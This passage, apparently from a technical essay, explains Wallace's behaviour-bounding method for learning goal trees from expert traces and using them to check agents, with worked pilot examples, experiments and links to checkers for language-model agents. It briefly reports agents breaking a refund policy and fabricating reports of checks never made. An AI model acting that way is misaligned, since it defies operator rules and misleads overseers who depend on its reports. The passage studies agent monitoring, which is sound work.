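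Balcan and colleagues prove that a checker built this way never accepts a faulty trace, even one quite unlike those it learned from. This matters at runtime because an agent whose step is rejected may keep trying others until its behaviour no longer resembles anything in the sample. A guarantee that held only for typical runs would be of little use by then.

Balcan and colleagues show that, for an arbitrary collection of models, the number of correct traces needed to learn this tightest fit can grow in proportion to $|H|$ instead of its logarithm. With $2^{1056}$ possible models, as in Wallace's count for 32 nodes, that many traces would be impossible to collect. The number of traces stays manageable if combining the requirements of any two models always gives another model in the collection.

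Wallace's labels and ordering constraints have this property because each one adds a requirement. If one model requires the pilot to set an altitude and another requires the altitude to come before the heading, the tree can hold both requirements. Straight boundaries in a plane lack this property because the overlap of several regions with straight edges can be any convex polygon. A program given points from only one side of a line therefore cannot reliably work out where the line is, though it could easily learn the line from labelled points on both sides.

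### Why more traces cure false alarms but not missed errors

With too few traces, the model includes constraints that are only coincidences. After one flight to AZ-12, it requires the pilot to set the altitude before computing the heading, and it will flag an agent that reverses the order. If the order doesn't matter, an expert will probably reverse it in a later flight, and the false alarm will disappear.

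The model misses errors when it is too weak to express the expert's standard. Suppose the pilot climbs before turning when in cloud, but turns first in clear air. The tree cannot refer to cloud, so once the traces include both orders, the learning program drops the constraint. The model then accepts an agent that turns first in cloud, and recording more flights will not restore the constraint. A single slip by the expert also causes the program to drop the constraint.

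A richer model could catch the error in cloud, but it would need more traces. Suppose an ordering constraint could depend on any one of 20 yes-or-no features of the situation, such as whether there is cloud. Each ordering entry would become 40 entries, one for each value of each feature. For a 32-node tree with at most three children per goal, the bound would rise from 675 traces to about 17,400. An engineer would also have to know which 20 features to record, and the model would be harder to read.

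### Learning a checker and learning a policy

A program such as KnoMic could use the same traces to learn a policy, a complete procedure for choosing the next action. Someone could then check another agent by comparing its choices with the policy's. Wallace accepts that an executable model like this would be the most effective at finding errors. But it would have to be complex, and a person might find it harder to use than the agent's hand-written rules.

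A checker can be simpler because it doesn't need to contain the reasoning behind each decision. The agent in Wallace's first test domain has to plan a route to the object it is looking for. A program that searches for a route may keep a list of possibilities it hasn't examined yet. To represent this search in the tree, a designer would have to create a separate goal for every combination of a state and a list. Wallace's tree leaves the search out, so it could not plan a route, but it can still show that the agent took steps in the wrong order.

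Checking isn't always easier than doing, though. Balcan and colleagues consider problems with exactly one accepted solution and a checker that judges every step. Anyone could use such a checker to find the solution by trying possible next steps until it accepts one, then repeating this for each later step. If there are few options at each step, checking is therefore about as hard as doing. A tree learned from a single trace is close to this case because it fixes all the actions and the order they come in. Further traces loosen these constraints, so the tree becomes less like a set of instructions.

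The gap can be very large when the checker judges only the finished answer. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle with one solution. A program can quickly check whether a proposed answer satisfies every condition, but if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can solve every such puzzle.

Machine learning research offers some support for the idea that a checker is also easier to learn. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites an earlier theoretical result that applies when experts solve the same problem in different ways. The shortfall of a policy that imitates them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of examples $n$, while the error of a learned checker shrinks roughly as $1/n$. A tenfold reduction would take about 100 times as many examples for the policy and ten times as many for the checker. But that checker learns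 from examples with reward scores, which is more information than Wallace's traces contain.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports experiments in which language models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles accurately without being able to produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route that visits every point in a network exactly once.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied a related question about training language models. Developers often use human preferences to train a separate model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This tends to work better than training the language model directly on the same preferences, even though the extra step cannot add information. Of the explanations they examined, they found most support for the idea that the scorer is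 simpler than the policy and so easier to learn. They also proved that, under idealised assumptions, the extra step gains nothing if the possible scorers correspond exactly to the possible policies. Their experiments were on text summarisation, so the results support Wallace's approach only by analogy.

A successful learned policy would still need checking. Wallace observes that people who run military and other critical systems often distrust learned programs and want a person to sign off on them. Signing off on a learned program is harder because no engineer has documented it or can explain what a particular part does.

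Language-model agents, which learn most of their behaviour, are a more recent example. Kamath and colleagues tested two 2025 frontier models on airline and retail tasks. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for conformance to the tool-use policies, and GPT-5 scored 83.7%. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although the customer had paid by credit card and the agent's instructions forbade the switch. A separate program that checked each tool call against formal rules raised both scores to 100%. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

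Those rules came from written policies. If a program learned both the policy and the checker from the same expert traces, a mistake in the traces could affect both. The checker could still catch cases where the policy had generalised badly, and an expert could read a tree of 32 nodes to look for mistakes.

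## Building the model from traces, step by step

Wallace uses a program called Create-Hierarchy to turn traces into a tree. It takes one behaviour trace and the tree built from all earlier traces, which is empty at the start, and outputs a tree that also covers the new trace. To learn from twenty flights, an engineer runs the program twenty times and feeds each result into the next run. The program never needs the old traces again, so the engineer can add a flight whenever a pilot records one.

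### Reading one trace

Create-Hierarchy reads the trace once, from beginning to end. It builds a working tree for the current trace and keeps this apart from the stored tree. It also keeps track of the goal stack, which lists the goals the actor is pursuing at that moment, from the overall mission down to the most specific subgoal, followed by the current action. For each entry in the trace, the program takes these steps:

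1. It compares the previous stack with the new one. Any goal that has disappeared counts as completed.
2. It merges each completed goal into the stored tree. If the stored tree has no node for the goal, the program copies the goal there with everything beneath it. Otherwise it loosens the stored constraints just enough to cover what the actor did this time.
3. It looks for each goal and action on the new stack in the working tree, under its parent. If it doesn't find one, it adds a node and requires it to come after the siblings already there.
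4. If it does find the node, it checks whether the actor has come back to it out of order, and removes any ordering constraint that this breaks. It also widens the node's permitted parameters to include the new values.

In the flight to waypoint AZ-12, the first entry has the goals Fly-Mission and Achieve-Waypoint and the action set-altitude. The program places these in the working tree, one below another. The next entry has the same goals and the action compute-heading, so the program adds that action beside set-altitude and requires it to come later. It does the same with set-heading. When Return-to-Base replaces Achieve-Waypoint on the stack, the program treats the waypoint as reached and copies Achieve-Waypoint and its three actions into the stored tree.

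Wallace gives the running time as $O(lN^2)$, where $l$ is the length of the longest trace and $N$ is the number of nodes in the goal hierarchy. Doubling the length of the longest trace at most doubles the work, while doubling the number of nodes can quadruple it, because the program may have to compare each node with every other. With 44 nodes and a longest trace of 200 entries, $lN^2$ is 387,200, which would take an ordinary computer much less than a second if each step is a simple comparison.

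The published pseudocode leaves some details to the implementer. It merges a goal only when a later entry shows that the goal has left the stack, so each trace must end with an empty-stack entry, or the last goals will never be merged into the stored tree. If a mission includes two waypoints, the program also has to clear Achieve-Waypoint from the working tree after the pilot reaches the first one. Otherwise it will treat the altitude change on the second leg as a late step of the first, and will drop the rule that the altitude change comes before the turn, even though the pilot followed it both times.

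### Three flights to a waypoint

After one flight, all three actions under Achieve-Waypoint are Always nodes and their order is fixed, so the model accepts only one sequence. The order consists of three constraints, one per pair of actions: set-altitude before compute-heading, set-altitude before set-heading, and compute-heading before set-heading.

On the next flight, the pilot computes the heading, sets the altitude and then sets the heading. This breaks only the constraint that set-altitude comes before compute-heading, so the program removes it. The model now accepts two of the six possible orders, the ones that end with set-heading. For this to work, the program has to store the order of every pair of actions. If it stored only a chain from each action to the next, removing the link between set-altitude and compute-heading would also lose the rule that set-altitude comes before set-heading,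 which the pilot followed on both flights.

On a third flight the pilot only sets the heading. The other two actions become Sometimes nodes, but their remaining ordering constraints still apply whenever they occur:

```
Achieve-Waypoint
  set-altitude        Sometimes
  compute-heading     Sometimes
  set-heading         Always
  Order: set-altitude before set-heading
         compute-heading before set-heading
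```

If no action occurs twice, the model accepts five sequences:

- set-heading
- set-altitude, set-heading
- compute-heading, set-heading
- set-altitude, compute-heading, set-heading
- compute-heading, set-altitude, set-heading

The pilot never flew either of the two-step sequences, but the model accepts them because it treats each Sometimes node as a separate choice. This is reasonable if the pilot skips set-altitude when the altitude is already right and skips compute-heading when the heading is already known, but wrong if the two actions belong together, perhaps because the pilot does both when flying alone and neither when following a leader. The tree cannot represent one Sometimes node requiring another, so more correct flights would never rule out the sequences with only one of the two actions.

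The original And/Or labels loosen the model much more on the third flight:

| Flights read | Sequences accepted with Always/Sometimes | Sequences accepted with And/Or |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 5 | 9 |
| No constraints at all | 15 | 15 |

These counts leave out the empty sequence, in which the pilot does nothing. The four extra sequences under And/Or are the ones in which the aircraft never turns: set-altitude alone, compute-heading alone, and both in either order.

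With repeats allowed, the tree accepts an unlimited number of sequences under either kind of label, because it does not count how often an action occurs. An agent could set its altitude ten times before turning and still pass.

### Starting strict and loosening

Create-Hierarchy starts with the strictest model that fits one trace and loosens it only when another trace requires this. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (Mitchell, 1997) describes a similar, simple program called Find-S. In the paper's example, Find-S learns which days Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. After one such day, it accepts only days with the same conditions: sunny and warm, with normal humidity, a strong wind, warm water and a steady forecast. Aldo then enjoys a day with high humidity, so the program drops the humidity requirement. After he enjoys another day, with cool water and a changing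 forecast, it requires only sun, warmth and a strong wind. It ignores the days that Aldo didn't enjoy.

For rules of this form, Find-S always ends with the most specific rule that covers the good days. It therefore has the same guarantee against missed errors, under the same conditions, as the tightest tree that fits a set of traces. However, neither Find-S nor Create-Hierarchy provides a way to tell whether learning is finished. An engineer could get a rough idea by holding back some of the expert's traces and counting how many violate the model.

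### Goals that end early and actions that belong elsewhere

The program treats a goal as completed once it leaves the stack, but a goal also leaves the stack when the pilot abandons it. Suppose a pilot sets the altitude for a waypoint, then spots an intruder and correctly goes after it. The program will record that the pilot achieved the waypoint by setting the altitude alone. Set-heading will become a Sometimes node, so the model will no longer require an agent to turn. To avoid this, the expert's annotations would have to mark each goal as achieved or abandoned, and the program would have to skip the abandoned ones.

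Wallace ran into a related problem with "floating operators", which are goals or actions that an actor takes up when the occasion arises, whatever else it is doing, such as answering a radio call on the way to a waypoint. Soar, the rule-based system in which Wallace built the test agents, does not support several goals at the same level, so programmers usually put such an action under the current goal. Create-Hierarchy then treats the radio call as a step toward the waypoint. On other flights the pilot reached the waypoint without a call, so an And goal turns into an Or goal and the model stops requiring any of its steps. Always/Sometimes labels reduce the problem, because only the radio call becomes a Sometimes node.

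Neither kind of label helps if the expert happened to answer the radio while heading for a waypoint and the agent answers it while returning to base. The action then appears in different parts of the two trees, so a comparison will report an error where there is none.

Wallace considers rewriting the traces so that each floating action has a fixed place in the tree, but expects this to take a lot of engineering and introduce new mistakes. An engineer could instead tag these actions so that the program handles them separately, which would probably take little effort. The simplest option is to leave these actions out. The check would then miss any errors in them, though Wallace thinks it might have missed those errors anyway, since such actions don't fit the tree.

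### Altitudes the pilot never chose

Once the pilot has set altitudes of 30,000 and 20,000 feet on different flights, the model also accepts any altitude in between, such as 25,000. It doesn't interpolate between names, so AZ-13 stays forbidden after flights to AZ-12 and AZ-14.

The model is right to accept 25,000 feet if the pilot's standard is a single range, because any range that includes both 20,000 and 30,000 also includes 25,000. But two flights can't show that the standard is a range. Suppose the airspace rules give even thousands of feet to westbound aircraft and odd thousands to eastbound ones, and the pilot flew west both times. The model would then accept an agent flying west at 25,000 feet, a height meant for oncoming traffic. More correct flights would not expose the problem, because each can only widen the range or leave it as it is.

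An engineer who knew about this rule could record altitudes as names instead of numbers. The model would then accept only altitudes the pilot had used, and would need many more flights to learn them all. The case for accepting 25,000 feet therefore depends on the engineer's decision to treat altitude as a range, which isn't tested against the traces. Wallace regards parameters as less interesting than the structure of the tree and gives them little space.

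At the edges of the range, the model tends to be too strict. Suppose the altitudes on $n+1$ flights are independent draws from the same distribution, with no two alike. Each flight is then equally likely to be the highest, and equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that the latest one falls outside the range of the $n$ before it is therefore

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

After two flights, the chance that the pilot's next flight has an altitude outside the range seen so far is two in three. It drops to 10% after 19 flights and 2% after 99. Pilots tend to choose round numbers, so altitudes will repeat and the real figures will be lower. An agent that flies exactly as the pilot does will still set off false alarms if the model comes from only a few flights.

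### An action that occurs twice

Suppose a pilot calls the control tower by tuning the radio and then sending a message. Sometimes the pilot then tunes the radio back to the team's channel. If A stands for tuning and B for sending, the pilot does either A, B or A, B, A. The pilot never starts with B, because the message would go out on the wrong channel.

Both uses of A share one node in the tree. When Create-Hierarchy reads A, B, A, it adds a node for A, then a node for B with the constraint that A comes before B. At the second A, it finds the existing node and removes the constraint, because A has now come after B. It can't require B to come before A either, since the pilot tuned the radio (A) before B. The tree is left with two unordered Always nodes, so it accepts B, A. Later traces of A, B will not restore the constraint. This is the failure that appeared in Wallace's testing.

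The shared node also combines the parameters of both uses of the radio. It permits both the tower's channel and the team's, so the model would accept an agent that tuned to the team's channel and sent the tower's message there.

A model can keep one entry per name and still reject the sequence B, A. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learn finite-state models from recordings of language-model agents, with one state for each kind of activity. The models also record which activity directly follows which, and which ones can begin a run. From the pilot's two sequences, such a model would learn that every call begins with A, so it would reject B, A at the first step. It would still accept A, B, A, B, A and so on without end, because the steps from A to B and back form a loop. Wallace's tree also accepts this repetition.

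Wallace suggests adding another layer of subgoals, so that the goal has two children, C and D. C is an Always node that contains A and B, in that order. D is a Sometimes node that comes after C and contains only A. The tree then accepts A, B and A, B, A, but not B, A. This also depends on the newer labels. With And/Or, the top goal would be an Or goal because D is optional, so the model would accept D without C. An agent that tuned the radio but never called the tower would then pass.

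In the radio example, C would naturally mean calling the tower, and D would mean returning to the team's channel. These subgoals would keep the two sets of channels apart, but someone has to notice the problem first. The expert then has to mark the new subgoals in the traces, and the agent has to report them too, which may mean changing its program. Wallace calls such changes ad hoc and offers them mainly to show what the newer labels can express.

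Another repair is to allow several nodes with the same name, so that the tuning before the message and the tuning after it are separate. The difficulty is deciding when to create a new node. If every occurrence gets its own node, the tree grows with the length of the trace. A pilot who corrects the heading 40 times on the way to a waypoint would produce 40 set-heading nodes, all of them required. A later flight with 38 corrections would make two of those optional, and one with 41 would add another node. The program would take longer to run and would need more flights before it stopped flagging ordinary variation.

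A simpler change, which Wallace does not discuss, would be to store a weaker constraint beside each existing one, requiring the first A to come before the first B. Both of the pilot's sequences satisfy this constraint, but the sequence B, A violates it. The change would double the number of ordering entries but add no nodes or annotations to the tree. The model would still confuse the two channels.

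### One mistaken trace

Create-Hierarchy treats every trace as correct, so it can't distinguish an expert's slip from an acceptable method that it hasn't seen before. As the chapter on Find-S warns, errors in the examples can "severely mislead" a program that only generalises. Any of the following slips, in a single trace, would damage the model learned from the three flights to the waypoint:

| Slip | Effect on the model | Sequences accepted |
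|---|---|---|
| The pilot turns, then notices the altitude is wrong and sets it | The altitude no longer has to come before the turn | 7 instead of 5 |
| The pilot sets the altitude and computes the heading but forgets to turn | set-heading becomes a Sometimes node | 9 instead of 5 |
| The pilot enters 300 feet instead of 30,000 | The permitted range becomes 300 to 30,000 feet | 5, at almost any altitude |

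Correct flights will not undo these changes, and recording more flights makes such damage more likely. Suppose the pilot makes a slip that breaks one particular constraint on 1% of flights, and the slips are independent. The chance that the constraint survives $n$ flights is $0.99^n$. This is 37% after 100 flights and about 0.1% after 675, the number the theoretical bound required for a 32-node tree with at most three children per goal. Even if the slip happens on one flight in a thousand, the constraint has only about an even chance of surviving 675 flights.

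A program can guard against incorrect traces by ignoring rare events. Cho and colleagues drop a transition between two activities if it occurs only once in all their traces, unless it is the only way to continue from that point. A similar rule for Wallace's tree would keep each constraint until two traces had broken it, and would prevent all the damage in the table. But the program would also ignore the flight on which the pilot only set the heading, which happened once and was correct, so it would raise a false alarm about an agent that did the same.

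A fixed threshold of two would also stop working as the collection grew, since a slip that occurs in 1% of flights would appear about seven times in 675 flights. The threshold would have to be a percentage of the flights, and the program would then discard correct procedures that the expert rarely needs, such as emergency procedures.

An expert could check the finished tree for missing constraints, but these are harder to notice than wrong ones. It would probably be easier to ask the expert each time a trace loosens the model. After the third flight to the waypoint, for example, the program could prompt the expert to say whether it was all right to turn without setting the altitude. The expert would be judging a particular flight, which is easier than stating a general rule from memory.

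The number of such questions is limited because the program can remove each constraint only once. A 32-node tree with at most three children per goal could produce at most 64 questions about labels and order, plus further questions about parameters. Asking them would catch only the slips that the expert recognises, and would take some of the expert's time after each flight that changed the model.

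## Comparing an agent's recorded behaviour with the model

To look for faults in an agent, Wallace runs Create-Hierarchy on both the agent's traces and the expert's, then compares the two trees. The agent passes if its tree is at least as strict as the expert's. Suppose a pilot always turns last on the way to a waypoint, after setting the altitude and computing the heading, but the agent occasionally turns first. The agent's tree will then lack an ordering constraint that the pilot's tree has, and the comparison will show the difference. A single trace can remove a constraint, so one early turn in twenty flights is enough. This sensitivity helps the method find an agent's rare faults, but it also makes the method vulnerable to an expert's slips.

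An agent whose tree is stricter than the expert's also passes. If the pilot sometimes skips set-altitude and the agent never does, the agent is still doing something the pilot does. An agent could therefore pass with only one way of flying each mission, even if the pilot has ten. Trainees might find such a wingman too predictable, but the comparison doesn't detect missing variety.

### Two boundaries and three regions

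Wallace orders trees that share the same goals and actions from strict to loose. Removing a constraint makes a tree slightly looser, and removing all of them leaves a bare tree, which records only which subgoals and actions belong to which goals. Behaviour bounding is named after two boundaries in this ordering, an upper one at the expert's tree with all its constraints and a lower one at the same tree with none.

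The boundaries create three regions. The examples below use the model as it was after the first two flights to waypoint AZ-12, when it required all three actions, with set-heading last.

| Region | Example of an agent's behaviour | Wallace's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the expert's constraints | Computes the heading, sets the altitude, turns | Very likely correct |
| Consistent only with the goal tree | Turns, then computes the heading and sets the altitude | Likely incorrect |
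| Inconsistent with the goal tree | Contacts the control tower as a step toward the waypoint | Incorrect |

The middle verdict is less certain because a constraint may be a coincidence that more expert traces would remove. Wallace is more confident about the shape of the tree, assuming it is easier to get right than the constraints. This fits the view that experts explain the broad structure of a task well and the details badly. Wallace suggests that engineers draw the lower boundary by hand while they interview the expert. They could then check the agent's rules against it before the agent first runs, when faults usually take less work to fix.

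Wallace based the boundaries on version spaces, which Tom Mitchell used to learn a category from examples. A version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples so far. Mitchell's program stores only the most specific hypotheses (the S-set) and the most general ones (the G-set), and the rest lie between these. Examples of the category make the S-set more general and counterexamples make the G-set more specific, until the two meet at the correct hypothesis.

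The upper boundary resembles the S-set, since each new expert trace can only loosen it. But when the comparison starts, Wallace treats the upper boundary as the correct description of the task, not as one limit on where that description might lie. The lower boundary is less like the G-set because it never moves. Tightening a G-set takes counterexamples, and expert traces contain none. The two sets in Mitchell's method meet when learning has succeeded, but if Wallace's boundaries met, the model would have lost all its constraints.

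### How much the bare tree excludes

Wallace calculates that even a tree without constraints excludes almost every possible order of actions. Wallace assumes that each action has its own name and occurs once, and that the actor finishes each goal before starting another at the same level.

A task might have two goals, one achieved by actions A and B and the other by C and D. The actor can pursue the goals in either order and do the actions within each goal in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences. Without the tree, the four actions could come in 4! = 24 orders. The tree excludes the other 16, including A, C, B, D, because they start the second goal before finishing the first.

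In general, if every goal has $b$ children and the tree has $d$ levels below the top goal, there are $b^d$ actions. The number of goals is

$$s = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{d-1}$$

The children of each goal can come in $b!$ orders, so the tree allows $(b!)^s$ of the $(b^d)!$ possible sequences. With two branches and a depth of four, there are 15 goals and 16 actions, and the share of sequences that fit is

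$$\frac{2^{15}}{16!} = \frac{32{,}768}{20{,}922{,}789{,}888{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{640\ \text{million}}$$

Flatter trees exclude fewer action sequences. If the same 16 actions are split evenly among four subgoals, about 1 sequence in 2.6 million fits the tree. If all 16 come directly under one goal, every sequence fits.

These figures overstate how well the bare tree finds faults. A faulty agent usually has most of the right goals and gets something wrong within one of them, rather than shuffling its actions at random. The bare tree accepts any order of steps within a goal. It also accepts any parameters, so an agent could fly to the wrong waypoint and still conform to the tree.

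The assumption about finishing goals matters too. An agent could produce A, C, B, D by switching back and forth between its two goals. Each action would still appear under the right goal, so the agent's tree would have the same shape as the expert's and the lower boundary would not exclude this behaviour. It does exclude behaviour in which the agent performs an action for the wrong goal, such as C for the goal that needs only A and B.

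### Kinds of error

To measure how well the whole method works, Wallace needed a way to classify an agent's errors. In the examples below, a pilot on patrol should fly between waypoints until an enemy appears, get clearance from the command centre and then engage.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent leaves out a goal or action | It engages without contacting anyone |
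| Commission | It substitutes a different goal or action | It contacts its wingman instead of the command centre, then engages |
| Intrusion | It adds a goal or action | It gets clearance but flies on to the waypoint before coming back to engage |
| Misplacement | It swaps two goals or actions | It engages, then asks for clearance |
| Duplication | It repeats one or more goals or actions inappropriately | It gets clearance, then asks for it again |

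Misplacement and duplication are compound errors, made up of simpler ones. For example, an agent that asks for clearance too late has omitted the request at the right point and added it at a later one. Duplication often happens because a programmer wrote the wrong condition for ending a goal or action. The tree is poorly suited to catching duplication because it doesn't count repeats.

One error can also lead to others. An agent that wrongly decides to return to base will then carry out every step of the return. Wallace calls the wrong decision the primary error and the steps that follow secondary errors, because correcting the decision removes them all. A report that identifies the decision is more useful to a programmer than one that lists every step.

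### Scoring a report

The comparison produces a list of differences, and Wallace scores this list in two ways:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{report density} = \frac{TP}{RP}$$

$TP$ is the number of true errors detected, $FN$ is the number missed and $RP$ is the number of items in the report. A sensitivity of 1 means the report covers every error in the traces. A low report density means a programmer has to read many items for each error found.

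Density can exceed 1 because one item can cover several errors. Suppose an agent should contact the control tower before it starts to land but sometimes does so afterwards. The report needs only one item to state that the contact does not always come first. Under Wallace's rules, that item counts as three detected errors, namely the misplacement and the omission and intrusion that make it up. A report with only this item has a density of 3, and adding 14 false items lowers the density to 3/15, or 0.2. A density of 0.2 can therefore mean that either one item in five or only one in fifteen is correct.

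The rules also give more weight to detected errors than to missed ones. Wallace counts missed errors as the smallest number of errors that would cover them, so a missed misplacement can count as one error and a detected one as three. A method that finds one of two such misplacements would then have a sensitivity of 3/(3+1), or 0.75, despite finding only half the faults. Behaviour bounding probably benefits from this more than simpler methods do, because it stores the order of steps directly and so tends to report compound errors.

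### How the experiments worked

Wallace compared behaviour bounding with two baselines that work directly on the traces, one using only the sequence of actions and the other only the sequence of goals. Both measure edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's sequence into the most similar expert sequence. Each edit counts as a possible error. For example, if the expert sets the altitude, computes the heading and turns, but the agent skips computing the heading, the distance is one because the missing step has to be inserted.

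The baselines keep details that the tree loses, such as repeated actions. But they flag correct behaviour unless the expert's traces include very similar behaviour, so they need far more traces than the tree does.

For each test, Wallace wrote a program to act as the expert and made random changes to its rules to create flawed agents. Wallace then compared the two sets of rules to predict the errors, collected traces and checked that each predicted error appeared in at least one trace. The exact form of an error often couldn't be predicted from the rules, so someone also had to list the errors in the traces by hand.

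For each flawed agent, Wallace divided the expert's traces and the agent's traces into subsets and compared each expert subset with each agent subset. The comparisons for one flawed agent form an experiment family. Comparisons within a family involve the same flaws and often the same traces, so they are not independent, and the results come from 13 flawed agents.

| | Object retrieval | MOUT |
|---|---|---|
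| Environment | Grid with no chance events | 3-D game world with frequent chance events |
| Nodes in the goal tree | 32 | 44 |
| Maximum depth of the tree | 5 | 6 |
| Goals and actions per trace | 20 to 30 | 30 to 200 |
| States visited per trace | About 65 | About 4,000 |
| Experiment families | 7 | 6 |

### Results in the simple domain

In the object-retrieval domain, behaviour bounding was at least as sensitive as the two baselines in six of the seven families. It also had a relatively high report density, because it covered groups of related errors with single items and produced few false items.

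The tree leaves out the agent's route planning, so in that respect the task was a fair test of Wallace's claim that a model can expose errors in behaviour it could not produce. The results support the claim.

The expert in the seventh family followed the A, B, A pattern that the tree cannot store. The flawed agent performed B, A, which the expert never did, but behaviour bounding found no difference between their trees. The baseline that used goal sequences found the error easily.

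### Results in the complex domain

MOUT (military operations in urban terrain) is the environment built on the video game Unreal. Its developers created it independently of the work on comparing behaviour, so they had no reason to make it suit the tree. Behaviour bounding did much worse there. In two of the six families it found none of the errors, giving a sensitivity of zero, because it had loosened part of the model too far. Each baseline scored zero in more than two families, though in some families a baseline was more sensitive than behaviour bounding.

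Behaviour bounding's clearest advantage was in report density. In the four families where it found any errors, its average density was 0.18, or about one error for every five or six items in the report. The baselines' densities were so low that Wallace doubts their reports would be useful even where they found more errors. Their densities were probably low because chance events make every run different, so the nearest expert trace differs from the agent's in many harmless ways, and the baselines report them all. The tree combines all the runs, so it has often already loosened its constraints enough to allow harmless variation.

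Many of the false items came from floating operators, such as answers to radio calls, which can appear in one part of the expert's tree and a different part of the agent's. When they do, the comparison places the agent's correct behaviour outside the lower boundary, where Wallace is most confident in the verdict. So the shape of the tree can be at least as hard to get right as the constraints.

When Wallace left floating operators out of the comparison, density rose in all four of the same families, and the average went from 0.18 to 0.35, or about one error for every three items. These averages omit the two families where the method found nothing. Counting those two as zero gives about 0.12 before the change and 0.23 after.

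Leaving out floating operators did not improve the results for the two failed families. All these results come from the original And/Or version of the model, which floating operators loosen more than they loosen the newer version.

### Whether the reports help programmers

A report with some false items may still help a programmer find a flaw sooner. Wallace tested this with five members of the Soar research group, each with at least six months' experience programming in Soar. They had to find and correct a flaw in each of two agents from the object-retrieval domain. The correct version had 78 rules, and each flawed version differed from it by one rule.

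These were the two agents mentioned earlier that found the object despite having an extra or a missing rule. Agent A's extra rule sometimes led it to pursue a goal that the correct agent would not have. Agent B lacked a rule for choosing between options, so it sometimes used the wrong parameters for a goal and for an action. The average trace was almost 70 steps long.

Each programmer worked on one agent with the report from behaviour bounding and on the other without it. Wallace varied which agent went with which condition and which condition came first. According to *Enabling Trust with Behavior Metamodels* (Wallace, 2007), the programmers saw the trees for both the correct agent and the flawed one when they had the report. Without it, they had recorded sequences of the correct agent's behaviour and could use any debugging technique. None had used the trees before, so they began with a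 15-minute tutorial.

Wallace recorded the time when a programmer correctly described the difference in behaviour, then the time when they were satisfied that they had corrected it. A paired t-test, which compares each person's two times, gave these results:

| Time measured | Effect of the report | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| To identify the error | Faster | .0006 |
| To identify and correct it | Faster | .0002 |
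| To correct it once identified | No significant difference | .85 |

With five people, a p-value of .0006 is possible only if all five identified the error faster with the report. The trees show how the behaviour differs but not which rule to change, so they should speed up identification but not repair, which fits the results. Every programmer's correction worked in both conditions.

The saving in ordinary use is harder to predict. Wallace acknowledges that the results could be a best case, because the errors were chosen to show the method's strengths, but also gives two reasons to expect larger savings elsewhere. In more complex tasks, a programmer without the report has more and longer traces to read, while one with it still has a single structure to look at. The interface was also an early version that nobody had tried to improve.

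The MOUT results weaken the first of these reasons. The MOUT traces were longer, but the reports also contained several items for each true error, and a programmer would have to investigate each item by looking at traces or rules. The programmers in the study also knew there was something to find, but towards the end of a real project a tester may read a report on an agent with no faults, and any time spent on false items is wasted.

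### What a perfect expert leaves untested

In all these experiments, a program stood in for the human expert. Wallace did this mainly to have ground truth, meaning a reliable record of which differences are errors. If an agent turns earlier than a pilot ever did in the recordings, it may be making a mistake or doing something the pilot would also do on another day. With two programs, Wallace could compare their rules to tell whether a difference was an error.

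Wallace admits that this may favour behaviour that is easy to program. The stand-in was also written in Soar, which organises an agent's goals in nearly the same way as the tree. Human pilots fit the tree less well because they may pursue two goals at once, announce a goal late or make slips. The correct agent in the debugging study had only four ways of doing its task, and a human expert would probably vary more. The comparison would then report more false errors until it had enough traces.

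The experiments also lacked a comparison with an agent that had no flaws. Report density includes false items, but an engineer can't use it to predict how long a report will be when nothing is wrong. Wallace could have measured this by splitting the stand-in expert's traces into two groups and comparing them as if they came from different agents, since every difference would have been a false alarm.

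More recent tests of language-model agents do include normal runs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs each run containing a deliberate fault with a clean run on the same input. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests a program that learns a hierarchy of tool calls from an agent's normal runs. The study used 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in each of two settings, healthcare and company purchasing, and the program's F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. F1 equals 1 when a checker raises no false alarms and misses no errors, and it falls when the checker does either.

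Liu and colleagues give an example of an error that Wallace's tree would miss. An agent at a clinic makes its tool calls in a normal order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The complaint and the department both appear in normal runs, and only the combination is wrong. Liu and colleagues' program separately checks whether a run's calls make sense together.

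The injected flaws were random changes to an agent's rules, which may not resemble the mistakes that developers make. Wallace replies that the comparison uses only behaviour, so the changes need only produce the same kinds of observable error. Together, the flawed agents made errors of all five kinds, which reasonably answers the worry that some kind was never tested. But sensitivity also depends on how common each kind is. A method that is good at finding misplacements and bad at finding duplications will score higher on a set of agents whose errors are mostly misplacements than on one whose errors are mostly duplications. Only a record of faults from real projects could show which set is more realistic.

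Wallace measured how many of the errors present in the traces the method could find, so the experiments also don't account for the chance that a fault never appears in the traces. If a fault appears in one run in a hundred, the chance that it appears in none of 20 independent runs is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, and in that case no comparison of those runs would reveal it, however sensitive the method.

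Researchers still inject errors for the reason Wallace gave. *Aegis* (2025) describes a program that inserts errors into successful runs of teams of language-model agents, so the faulty agent and the kind of error are known in advance. But *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same injected fault and end the same way even though only one of the agents saw evidence that something was wrong. Wallace met a similar difficulty when it was not clear from the altered rules what errors to expect, and someone had to read the traces.

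Tests that inject faults may miss some failures that occur naturally. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classifies the naturally occurring faults behind failed runs of language-model agents. In 42% of cases, the agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 26% it fabricated something, for example by reporting a check it had never made, and in 11% it misread or dropped an observation.

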